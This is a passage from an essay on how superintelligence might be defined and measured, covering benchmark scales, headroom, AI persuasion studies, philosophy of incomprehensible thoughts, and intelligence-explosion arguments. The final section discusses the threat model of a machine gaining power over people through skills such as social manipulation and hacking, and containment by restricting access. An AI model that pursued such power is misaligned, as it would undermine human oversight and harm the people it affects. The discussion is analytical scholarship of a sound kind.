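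The data do not establish that the index is an interval scale, on which the step from 150 to 160 would be as big as the step from 140 to 150. Ten points change the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor at every level, but this follows from the choice of curve. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend every curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Epoch's version is convenient and may make trends easier to extrapolate, but that is not evidence that its steps are equal.

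Placing people on the index would require giving them the benchmarks, and testers would again have to choose between one person and a team of specialists. Measuring far above the human level is harder, because somebody has to mark the answers. In chess, the rules determine who has won, even if no person understands the moves. A benchmark can work this way when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Anyone with a calculator can check the factors of a large number, and a computer can check a formal proof. There is no such check for a task like writing a wise constitution, and a scale that depends on human markers may stop near the level of the best marker.

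### Multiples of the gap between people

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, measures this distance against differences between people. It counts a system as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. This gives "far" a definite size, and each task can have its own unit, such as Elo points for chess or pounds for fundraising.

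In chess, the required rating is 2,840 plus twice the gap between 2,840 and the typical professional's rating, so it depends heavily on who counts as a typical professional.

| Assumed rating of the typical professional | Carlsen's lead | Rating a superintelligence needs | Would a program rated 3,640 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (grandmaster standard) | 340 | 3,520 | Yes |
| 2,000 (strong amateur) | 840 | 4,520 | No |
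| 1,600 (ordinary club player) | 1,240 | 5,320 | No |

The AI Futures Project anticipated this problem. It defines "the median professional" as the median we would get if everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance test, trained professionally for the task. Otherwise the threshold would depend on how many people a profession admits and how good they are. This correction is sensible, but the program qualifies only if the median SAT-taker would reach a chess rating of at least 2,440 after years of training, and nobody knows what rating they would reach.

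The project measures the gaps in standard deviations. This involves imagining an unlimited number of people drawn from parallel Earths, finding the AI's percentile among them, and converting that percentile into a position on a bell curve. If a million people trained in chess, the best of them would be about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence would have to be about 14.3 above it, a level that fewer than one person in 10^45 would reach. This measure has the same problem as an IQ of 6,455, since it ranks the machine within a population that nobody can observe.

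There may also be a rating that no human brain could reach on any Earth. A program above that limit would outperform 100% of the imagined people, so the conversion would put it infinitely many standard deviations above the median, whether it beat the limit by one Elo point or by a thousand. Measuring the distance in Elo points avoids this problem, but the two methods agree only if the ratings of trained players follow a bell curve all the way up.

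Scores with a maximum cause a different failure. If the median professional gets 60% on a test and the best human gets 90%, a superintelligence that had to beat the best human by twice that gap would need 150%. If we measure errors instead, the best human makes a quarter as many as the median professional, so we could require the machine to cut the best human's errors by a factor of four twice, from 10% to about 0.6%. A machine could do this by scoring about 99.4%. Whether superintelligence is possible at this task therefore depends on which of two reasonable scales we choose.

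### A lead that is certain but small

Other proposals measure how sure we are that an AI is ahead of humans, which is easy to confuse with how far ahead it is. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines six levels of AI, from fixed office automation to superintelligence. The name refers to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use.

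To reach the top level, a system must outperform groups of experts in every family of tasks by a standardised margin:

m = (average lead) / (s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, which measures how much the average lead would typically vary if testers drew a new set of tasks. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2, a common standard for ruling out luck. With scores from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the test gives these results:

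| Average lead | Number of tasks | Standard error | Margin | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | No |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.005 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.0005 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 25 | 0.02 | 1.5 | No |

A lead of 0.01, or one percentage point, fails with 100 tasks and passes with 400, although the system is no better. With enough tasks, any consistent lead will pass, however small, while a lead of 0.03 can fail with only 25 tasks. To measure the size of the lead, testers could report it directly or divide it by s without the √n. They could then require that figure to exceed some minimum, such as 0.2, even after allowing for the standard error.

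One of Chojecki's five further conditions concerns size, and requires the system's overall index to have risen by two fixed steps since the previous level. Because a gain of 0.05 means something different at 0.50 than at 0.90, Chojecki measures the steps by odds or by the remaining shortfall from 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 removes a tenth of the shortfall, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 removes half of it.

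This condition measures the system's progress but cannot measure how far it is above people. Each of the index's ten components has a maximum of 1, which Chojecki suggests testers might set at the performance of an expert team. A system that matched the team and one that did ten times as well would then both score 1.

### Headroom

How far a machine can surpass humans at a task also depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. If headroom is small, even an unlimited mind can be only slightly better than the best human.

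We can measure the headroom above the human level exactly in solved games, where we know the result of perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts (checkers) is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost only a handful of games in more than forty years, so a perfect player could hardly have had better results. People are further from perfect play in some chess endgames. Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves, which no grandmaster could find unaided.

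Nobody has solved chess from the opening position, but most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, ratings become compressed near the top. A program that drew 98 games out of 100 against a perfect player and lost the other two would be only about 7 Elo points behind, even if the perfect player saw every consequence of every move and the program saw only a small fraction of them.

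Measurement limits how far ahead weather can be forecast. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its present state grow rapidly into large ones. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold, which takes about 20 days. Making every measurement a thousand times more precise would add another 20 days, or fewer in the real atmosphere, where very small errors grow faster. A brilliant forecaster with the same instruments would still be limited by what the instruments had missed.

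Genewein and colleagues list broader limits that apply to any intelligent system. They include limited knowledge, the time that experiments take, and the energy and materials needed to rearrange matter. Some of the limits they name can be expressed in numbers:

- **The speed of light.** A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that would feel like 18.5 hours, so a fast mind spread across the planet would be slow to consult itself.
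- **The energy cost of computation.** Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, a machine using 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, could erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Modern computers need far more energy than this for each bit, so there is a lot of room for improvement.
- **Computational complexity.** For some puzzles, every known method of finding the exact answer takes about twice as long each time we add an item. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more items in the same time.

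The list also includes physical limits on the speed of computation and on how much information can fit into a given space. Logic sets limits too, such as the lack of any general method for telling whether a program will ever stop, though a machine might still be able to tell for many more programs than we can. The limits from complexity theory also leave room in practice, because they often concern worst cases and exact answers. For example, a delivery company can usually accept a route that is 1% longer than the best one.

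These limits show that intelligence has an upper bound in the physical world, just as AIXI is the upper bound in Legg and Hutter's theory. But they are of very little use for working out how far people are from that bound at any particular task. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine from the limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. We usually have to wait until something outperforms us at a practical task to find out how much room for improvement there was.

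An argument can easily assume that there is room to outperform experts without establishing it, as Chojecki's main theorem does. The theorem states that an AI at the level Chojecki calls "baby AGI" will become superintelligent in a finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that the AI's margin over experts keeps growing in every family of tasks until it passes the test. If experts already perform perfectly in one family, the margin cannot grow there.

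### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be close to the best possible performance in persuasion and forecasting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of one kind of persuasion, in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in opinion with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

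The human persuaders had considerable help. One group was the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

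| Persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, so even expert humans were well below what is possible on this task. The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of 275 individuals, and none matched the AI. The best achieved 9.9 points, 4.0 fewer than the AI. The coaching may not have helped at all, since the debaters improved on their own earlier results by only 1.0 point, which is small enough to be due to chance.

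We can also apply the AI Futures Project's rule to these numbers. If the typical professional persuades as well as the average elite debater did before coaching, the best human leads by 1.6 points, and a superintelligent persuader needs 9.9 + 3.2 = 13.1 points, which the AI exceeds at 13.9. If the typical professional is no better than a randomly chosen person, the threshold rises to 20.3 and the AI falls well short. The estimates for individuals are too uncertain to settle whether the AI qualifies, but the result depends on the choice of professional, as it did in chess.

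The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

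The tie shows only that these debaters and these models were about equally good under those conditions. It doesn't show that the best humans already choose their arguments as well as possible and lack only typing speed. A better model might find more persuasive short messages. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by providing information, and a tight word limit probably weakens that strategy more than others. In an election campaign run by text message, the AI's speed is also part of its ability, because no opponent will make it wait.

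The last experiment measured persuasion in money, a more natural unit than points of agreement. The AI raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. Money has a true zero, so "three times as much" has a clear meaning. But neither this experiment nor those on opinions tested whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns. The researchers also tested only text. An experienced canvasser on a doorstep can use their voice and expression and see how the listener reacts, so the human level may be higher in person.

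### Forecasting

In forecasting, the room for improvement over humans is harder to measure because nobody knows the true probability of an election result. If Astral Codex Ten is right that machines have overtaken the best human forecasters, then people were below the best possible accuracy, but we still wouldn't know how far below.

A tournament can fail to identify even a perfect forecaster. In the earlier example of an election with a 70% favourite, the perfect forecaster's expected Brier score was 0.21 and the good human's was 0.2125. On any one question, luck matters much more than this difference of 0.0025. The expected lead would reach two standard errors only after about 1,340 independent questions of the same kind. A tournament with 100 questions would probably have no clear winner.

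It is also unclear whether to call this lead large. The perfect forecaster's score is only about 1% better than the human's, so the lead is small as a share of the total error. But the lead includes all of the error that anyone could have avoided, so it is as large as it could be by that measure.

The room for improvement also grows if finding information counts as part of the task. Suppose a better search, or a poll nobody had thought to commission, would justify 90% confidence in the winner. The best possible expected score would then be 0.09 instead of 0.21. The good human forecaster could improve by about 0.12, nearly fifty times as much as by judging the old information perfectly. People might therefore score close to the best possible in a tournament that gives every competitor the same evidence, but far from it in one that lets them investigate.

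Combining forecasts can reveal room for improvement even when the true probabilities are unknown. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a human forecasts 65% while a machine forecasts 75%. Each forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.2125, while their average, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. If such averages reliably beat both humans and machines across many questions, neither has reached the best possible accuracy. If averaging doesn't help, both may have reached it, or they may be making the same mistakes.

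## Whether there could be thoughts no human can understand

A machine could beat people on every test and still, like a brilliant colleague, have only thoughts that people could follow once they were explained. Bostrom's quality superintelligence is supposed to be better in kind, and the clearest meaning of that phrase is that it would have some thoughts no human could understand. Philosophers disagree about whether such thoughts are possible, and even about whether the idea makes sense.

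### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that at least the extreme version of this idea made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the view that people of different cultures or periods may have different "conceptual schemes", systems of categories so unlike each other that one group's beliefs have no counterpart in the other's. He noticed that people who describe alien schemes always do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi, a Native American language, could not be "calibrated" with English, and then explained in English what Hopi sentences meant.

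Davidson holds that people share a conceptual scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A completely alien scheme would therefore be a language of which we could translate no significant part. But we would need some reason to call it a language rather than noise, and that reason could not depend on translating it.

One possible reason an alien language could not be translated is that it organises the world in its own way. Davidson replies that organising requires several things to organise. Someone told to organise a closet, but not the shoes and shirts in it, would be bewildered. If the aliens are organising the same things we talk about, we have something in common with them and can start translating.

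The other possible reason is that the aliens' sentences fit all the evidence anyone could ever have. Davidson argues that this just means the sentences are true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He then argues that we do not understand truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed that a theory of truth for a language must give, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence into English. We could not write that half for an untranslatable sentence, so Davidson concludes that we would not know what we meant by calling it true.

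Davidson also considers languages that we can translate in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are sailing boats with two masts.) He may have misidentified the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You cannot work out what he believes without knowing what he means, or the other way round, so to get started you have to assume he is right about most things. Davidson concludes that when others seem to think differently from us, no evidence can force us to decide whether they have different concepts or different opinions.

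If Davidson is right, we could never have good grounds for saying that a machine had a completely alien system of thought. But a superintelligence might talk to us normally about the weather and tax law and still have a few ideas that we could not translate. Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, because the parts we do understand help us see what has gone wrong.

He also mentions in passing that he will "neglect possible asymmetries", but we should expect an asymmetry between a superintelligence and us. It would easily recognise our speech as language and could translate everything we say, while we could translate only some of what it says.

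Davidson discusses a case in which we would learn about an untranslatable language from somebody else. We can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replies that if a Saturnian told us this, we would start to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. But if our translations of Saturnian had worked for years, and the Saturnians kept building excellent engines from Plutonian instructions, the best explanation would seem to be that they were telling the truth. We might one day hear about a machine's ideas in much the same way, from another machine that we understood better.

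*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes a different step, Davidson's inference that there are no alternative schemes because there are no untranslatable languages. It uses his own work to construct counterexamples to this inference and accuses him of equivocating.

### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). According to *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009), Nagel was attacking the thesis that everything that exists must be "possibly conceivable by us". Something counts as possibly conceivable if we could learn to conceive of it, as someone who has never seen or heard of snow could learn to conceive of snow falling. It does not count if we would need dramatically better minds, because Edward takes "us" to mean people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own.

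Nagel's example is people with a permanent mental age of nine, an older way of describing some lifelong intellectual disabilities, who will never be able to conceive of some things that other people can. He then imagines beings as far above us as we are above them, and suggests that they might conceive of things we never could. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books makes the same point by suggesting that we may be as unable to grasp the concepts needed for a more advanced physics as dogs are to grasp calculus.

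Someone who will never understand calculus can still say, truly and meaningfully, that there are mathematical facts they will never understand. It is not clear why humans in general couldn't say the same of some thoughts, so it is hard to maintain that the idea of thoughts no human can understand is nonsense.

Nagel does not show that we are in this position. Anyone who accepts Deutsch's universality claim, that a human can in principle understand anything that can be understood, will reply that most people have passed a threshold that dogs have not, and that there is no further threshold. Edward objects that Nagel explains only why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp, much as someone might argue against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. Nagel does not answer Davidson's actual argument, which appeals to Tarski.

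Edward's own example suggests that Nagel and Davidson could both be right. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board, but the child can't follow. Further tests suggest that the child will only ever understand much simpler cases. Yet the child knows every word in the explanation, including "king", "move" and "checkmate". Likewise, we might be able to translate everything a superior being says into English and still find parts of the translation that no human could understand.

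A machine's thoughts could be beyond human understanding without involving mysterious new concepts. The longest wins in solved chess endgames, which take more than 500 moves, may already be an example. Anybody can read the moves without understanding why the first one was better than the alternatives.

Edward does not specify what stops the child from understanding, and the dispute depends on how much the child could understand with help. If the child just can't keep four moves in mind at once, notes and diagrams might help, and the players would be better equipped than the child but would not have a different kind of mind. If no amount of help would work, the difference is deeper.

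### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for limits on understanding that no help could overcome. In his 1989 definition, a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its procedures for forming concepts "cannot extend" to a grasp of it, though another type of mind might grasp it. McGinn thinks that the relation between consciousness and the brain has a natural explanation that humans will never grasp. In his view, we understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and consciousness cannot be understood that way.

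The linguist Noam Chomsky calls it a truism that there are limits to what humans can understand, since the brain is a biological organ like any other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and argued that the structure of any finite mind, evolved or not, makes some thoughts impossible for it. If so, there would also be thoughts that a superintelligence could not have, and these might include some that humans can.

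Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that McGinn and Chomsky confuse having a correct theory with finding it intuitive. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but probably none of them can picture one as easily as a cube. Physicists can't visualise curved space-time, but they use the theory of it to make satellite navigation work. McGinn reports that his head spins when he thinks about consciousness and the brain, but quantum mechanics has the same effect on people and still makes extremely accurate predictions.

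They also object that nobody does science with their brain alone. They imagine extraterrestrials who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space or quantum physics. Our brains have hardly changed since then, but we came to understand both with the help of writing, mathematics, instruments and one another.

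Intuition can improve too. Someone new to quantum mechanics has to trust the calculation, while an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before working it out. Boudry and colleagues attribute some of this improvement to metaphors, which people can build on one another. Newton explained the orbits of planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the electrons in an atom to orbiting planets.

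This is a good reply to McGinn, who claims to know that humans will never solve one particular problem. To know that, he would have to rule out every tool people might invent. But Boudry and colleagues concede that some parts of reality may never be fully represented and some theories never fully understood. The history they rely on is also a biased sample, because it includes the once-baffling subjects that people eventually understood but not the subjects nobody has managed even to ask about.

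They expect progress to get slower and slower near any limit, rather than stop suddenly. The difference may matter little in practice to anyone competing with a much faster mind, as with the proof that would take 1,900 years to read.

Boudry and colleagues also count what a community understands collectively as human understanding. Probably no single scientist understands everything involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN in 2012, but in their view the scientific community does. If so, humanity already understands some theories that no individual does. Whether these count as thoughts "no human can understand" depends on whether the comparison is with individuals or communities. The same choice mattered for Good's machine and the firm of ten thousand people.

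David Wolpert, who co-wrote the best-known "no free lunch" theorems, has less faith in tools such as mathematics than Boudry and colleagues, who describe it as an "indefinitely extensible" language. In his 2022 essay *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, he emphasises how limited human language is and asks whether human mathematics must share its limits because people formulate it in that language. He mostly raises questions and does not claim to prove that anything lies beyond our mathematics.

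Most real numbers cannot be individually described in any language, because there are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols. A machine that used finite strings would have the same limit, so this does not give such a machine an advantage over us. To show that language limits humans in particular, someone would have to find a limit that we have and another mind lacks.

### Using, checking, learning and finding

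People who ask whether we could "understand" a machine's ideas may be asking whether we could use a result, check that it is correct, learn it from a good enough teacher, or have found it ourselves. The answers to these four questions can differ even for a single result.

| Person and result | Uses it? | Can check it? | Can be taught it? | Could have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver following a satnav that relies on relativity | Yes | Only by seeing whether the directions work | Perhaps | Almost certainly not |
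| A physics student learning relativity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Edward's child and the checkmate in four | No | No | No | No |
| A dog and the medicine in its food | Yes | No | No | No |

Whether a thought is closed to us depends mostly on whether we could be taught it. If no teacher could get a thought across to us, it would be closed in Nagel's sense and would refute Deutsch. Thoughts that we could learn but would never have found ourselves are much less mysterious. Most people are in that position with most of science, and nobody concludes that Einstein had a different kind of mind from his readers. However, a machine that produced such ideas every day would have a great advantage over anyone who had to wait for it to explain them.

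### Why checking can be easier than finding

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, explains how people might check results that they could never have found. Suppose a school has 60 exams to fit into three time slots, and no pupil can sit two exams at once. Someone can check a proposed timetable for clashes in an afternoon at most by going through the pupils one by one. But there are 3⁶⁰ possible timetables, about 4 × 10²⁸, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than a trillion years to try them all.

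A good program would rule out most of the timetables without trying them, and could easily handle 60 exams. But for every known method, the time needed in the worst cases still grows exponentially with the number of exams, so no computer could use them to solve those cases for a large enough school. The time needed to check a timetable grows far more slowly.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, there will always be problems whose solutions a person with a modest computer can recognise but could not reliably have found.

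This works best when the answer is yes. A machine that claims a timetable exists can show us one. If it claims that none exists, there may be no short proof, and we might have to follow a very long argument that rules out every possibility.

A checker who can ask questions can do more. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. The man puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the man has excellent evidence that the balls differ, but he still does not know what red looks like.

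Computer scientists call this kind of questioning an interactive proof. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a checker with limited time can use it to test any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it directly would take exponentially long. The checker has to make some random choices and needs a partner able to work out the answers, but does not have to trust the partner.

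A person can check a result without understanding it. The colour-blind man knows that the balls differ, but he could not sort another pair by colour. Someone who understands a result can usually do more with it, such as predict what would happen if the problem changed slightly, or spot a mistake in a similar argument. The expert in quantum mechanics described by Boudry and colleagues can do this, while the beginner can only confirm that each line of the calculation follows.

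### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers have directly tested whether people can learn ideas from a machine that outperforms them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

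AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a way of weighting and adding these numbers so that the total is high when the concept applies. To find such weights without knowing the concepts in advance, they searched for ones that gave higher totals to the lines of play AlphaZero selected than to lines it had explored and rejected.

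Most weights found this way could be meaningless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained another AI on examples of it and tested whether that AI chose better moves in new examples. To check that it was novel, they compared the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games, and kept concepts that the human games did not capture well.

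Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. The grandmasters learned from examples, so the researchers did not have to describe the concepts in words.

This is encouraging evidence that some of the ideas in AlphaZero's play were undiscovered but within human reach. But four people are a very small sample, and no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. The grandmasters could also have learned to imitate AlphaZero's style without understanding why its moves were good.

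The filter for teachability limits the conclusion further. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another AI had failed to learn, because they wanted concepts they could teach. If AlphaZero has ideas that no human could learn, they may well have been discarded too. The study shows that at least some machine concepts can probably be taught, but it can't be used to estimate what share cannot.

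In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The network processes each position in successive layers. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%.

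Lomasov and colleagues call these deeper representations "alien". They do not match concepts people already have, but people may still be able to learn them. The researchers in the AlphaZero study deliberately selected unfamiliar concepts, and the grandmasters appear to have learned some of them. A network can also use a concept without storing it in a form that we can easily detect.

### Proofs that people can check but not follow

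The gap between what people can check and what they can understand is much wider in mathematics than in chess. In 2016, three computer scientists settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The question was whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. We can do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

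The possible colouring is easy to check, because a short program can search the researchers' example for triples of a single colour. The proof that a colouring becomes impossible is about 200 terabytes, far too long for anyone to read. Other programs can verify it, so we have excellent reason to believe the theorem. But the proof doesn't help anyone understand why the limit is 7,825, and there may be no better reason than that the cases happen to work out that way.

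Some facts may have no explanation shorter than an enormous list of cases, which complicates the search for thoughts that are closed to us. A superintelligence may have no insight into such a fact that we lack. It could hold the whole list in mind at once, but that would be an advantage in memory. A proof would show that a machine's thinking is qualitatively better than ours only if it contained an explanation that the machine grasped and we could not.

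The question has become more pressing because machines now write proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of machine-written mathematical proofs, some of them verified in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a small program can check every step. When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem without following the argument. They still have to understand the theorem, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If that statement leaves out a condition or defines a term oddly, a valid proof may establish something other than what people think it does.

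When Lean has not checked a proof, mathematicians have to check it by reading it, and understanding the proof is part of that check. An expert reading a long argument looks hardest at the places where they expect such arguments to fail, but if the ideas are unfamiliar, they may not know where those places are.

Mathematicians had a similar debate about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true.

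The four-colour theorem was first proved in 1976, with the help of a computer. The newness of that proof was no evidence that a humanly readable one was impossible, and the same is true of the machine-written proofs of 2026. Yet after fifty years, every known proof of the four-colour theorem still relies on a computer. There may be a short, illuminating proof that people cannot find, or there may be no such proof for any mind to understand.

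## What arguments about superintelligence need from a definition

A machine could be dangerous even if people were able to follow every thought it had. The usual argument that superintelligence threatens humanity relies on four other claims:

1. Machines could become better than people at designing machines.
2. Better machines would design still better ones, so the gains could compound.
3. A machine with far superior abilities could gain power over people.
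4. High ability is compatible with almost any goal, so such a machine might use its power to our harm.

The claims about design and compounding go back to Good, and the claim about goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Writers often use the word "intelligence" in all four claims, but the claims require different things of its definition.

### An order, a quantity or a single skill

Good's definition required a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but his argument needs only the part about design. To say that machines could become better designers than people, we only need to be able to rank them on that one skill. Testers could give a machine and a team of engineers the same budget and see which produced the better AI, though they would have to decide how to judge the results. The machine could outperform the engineers on this test even if it were very bad at writing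 poetry.

Intelligence can compound only if it is a quantity. The philosopher David Chalmers shows why in *The Singularity* (2010), which gives an unusually careful version of Good's reasoning. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition compares the sizes of two gaps, so it already requires more than a ranking. He then assumes a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

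If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor will be over 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%. In both cases every machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, so someone who knew only how the machines ranked couldn't tell an explosion from a process that was levelling off.

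The choice of scale matters as well. Suppose each generation of machines finishes a design in half the time the previous one took.

| Generation | Days per design | Designs in 32 days | Share of the original time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 93.8% |
| 6 | 1 | 32 | 96.9% |

The number of designs explodes while the share of time saved levels off, although both columns describe the same machines. We can choose between these two measures because a company that sells designs cares how many it gets. Nobody has a comparable reason to prefer one scale of intelligence over another. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but we have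 no experience of judging minds far above our own.

Speed is easier to define because it has a unit. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky, which assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. If the designers themselves run on the computers they improve, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings long before that, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, but the argument has a clear meaning. In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes this speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and asks what the second could mean.

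Even with an agreed scale, someone would have to show that the gains compound. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on growth assumptions they have not adequately supported. A better definition would make those assumptions easier to test but would not provide evidence for them.

The claim about power requires a definition that specifies which skills the machine has and whom it is compared with. In his 2014 book, Bostrom lists strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and the ability to improve one's own intelligence. A single overall score would not show which of these skills a machine had. The machine should be compared with whoever would try to stop it, probably governments and companies with their own AI rather than the cleverest individual.

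The size of the machine's lead also matters, because the two sides may start with very different resources. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a club player they would easily beat in an ordinary game. To know whether a machine with few resources could overcome a state, we would need to know how much skill it takes to make up for a lack of money, equipment and access. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection applies here, since they think people can keep a very capable system from becoming powerful by restricting what it can access.

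The orthogonality thesis does not require a scale of intelligence, but it does restrict what "intelligence" can mean. If we defined intelligence to include wanting good things, a highly intelligent being with terrible goals would be impossible by definition, and we would need another word for a machine that was very good at pursuing them.

### Chalmers's substitute for intelligence

Chalmers expects some readers to deny that intelligence exists, so he restates the argument using two other capacities, G and H. G is any capacity, such as programming ability, that helps its owner create systems with more of it. H is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons, and it must increase when G increases enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then both G and H will explode unless something prevents it.

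In his formal version, G(x) is the amount of G that system x has, and G′(x) is the highest amount in any system that x can create. Suppose humans have a G of 100 and can build a system with at most 120, which is 1.2 times their own. If the ability to create systems grows at least in proportion to G, the best system that this one can create will have a G of at least 144. The next will have at least 172.8, and 26 such steps from the human level would take G to more than 100 times that level.

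The link between G and H can be much looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. This link fails where H has a ceiling, since no amount of programming ability would let anyone write a program that beats perfect play at draughts. Chalmers can accept such limits as long as they are far enough above the human level.

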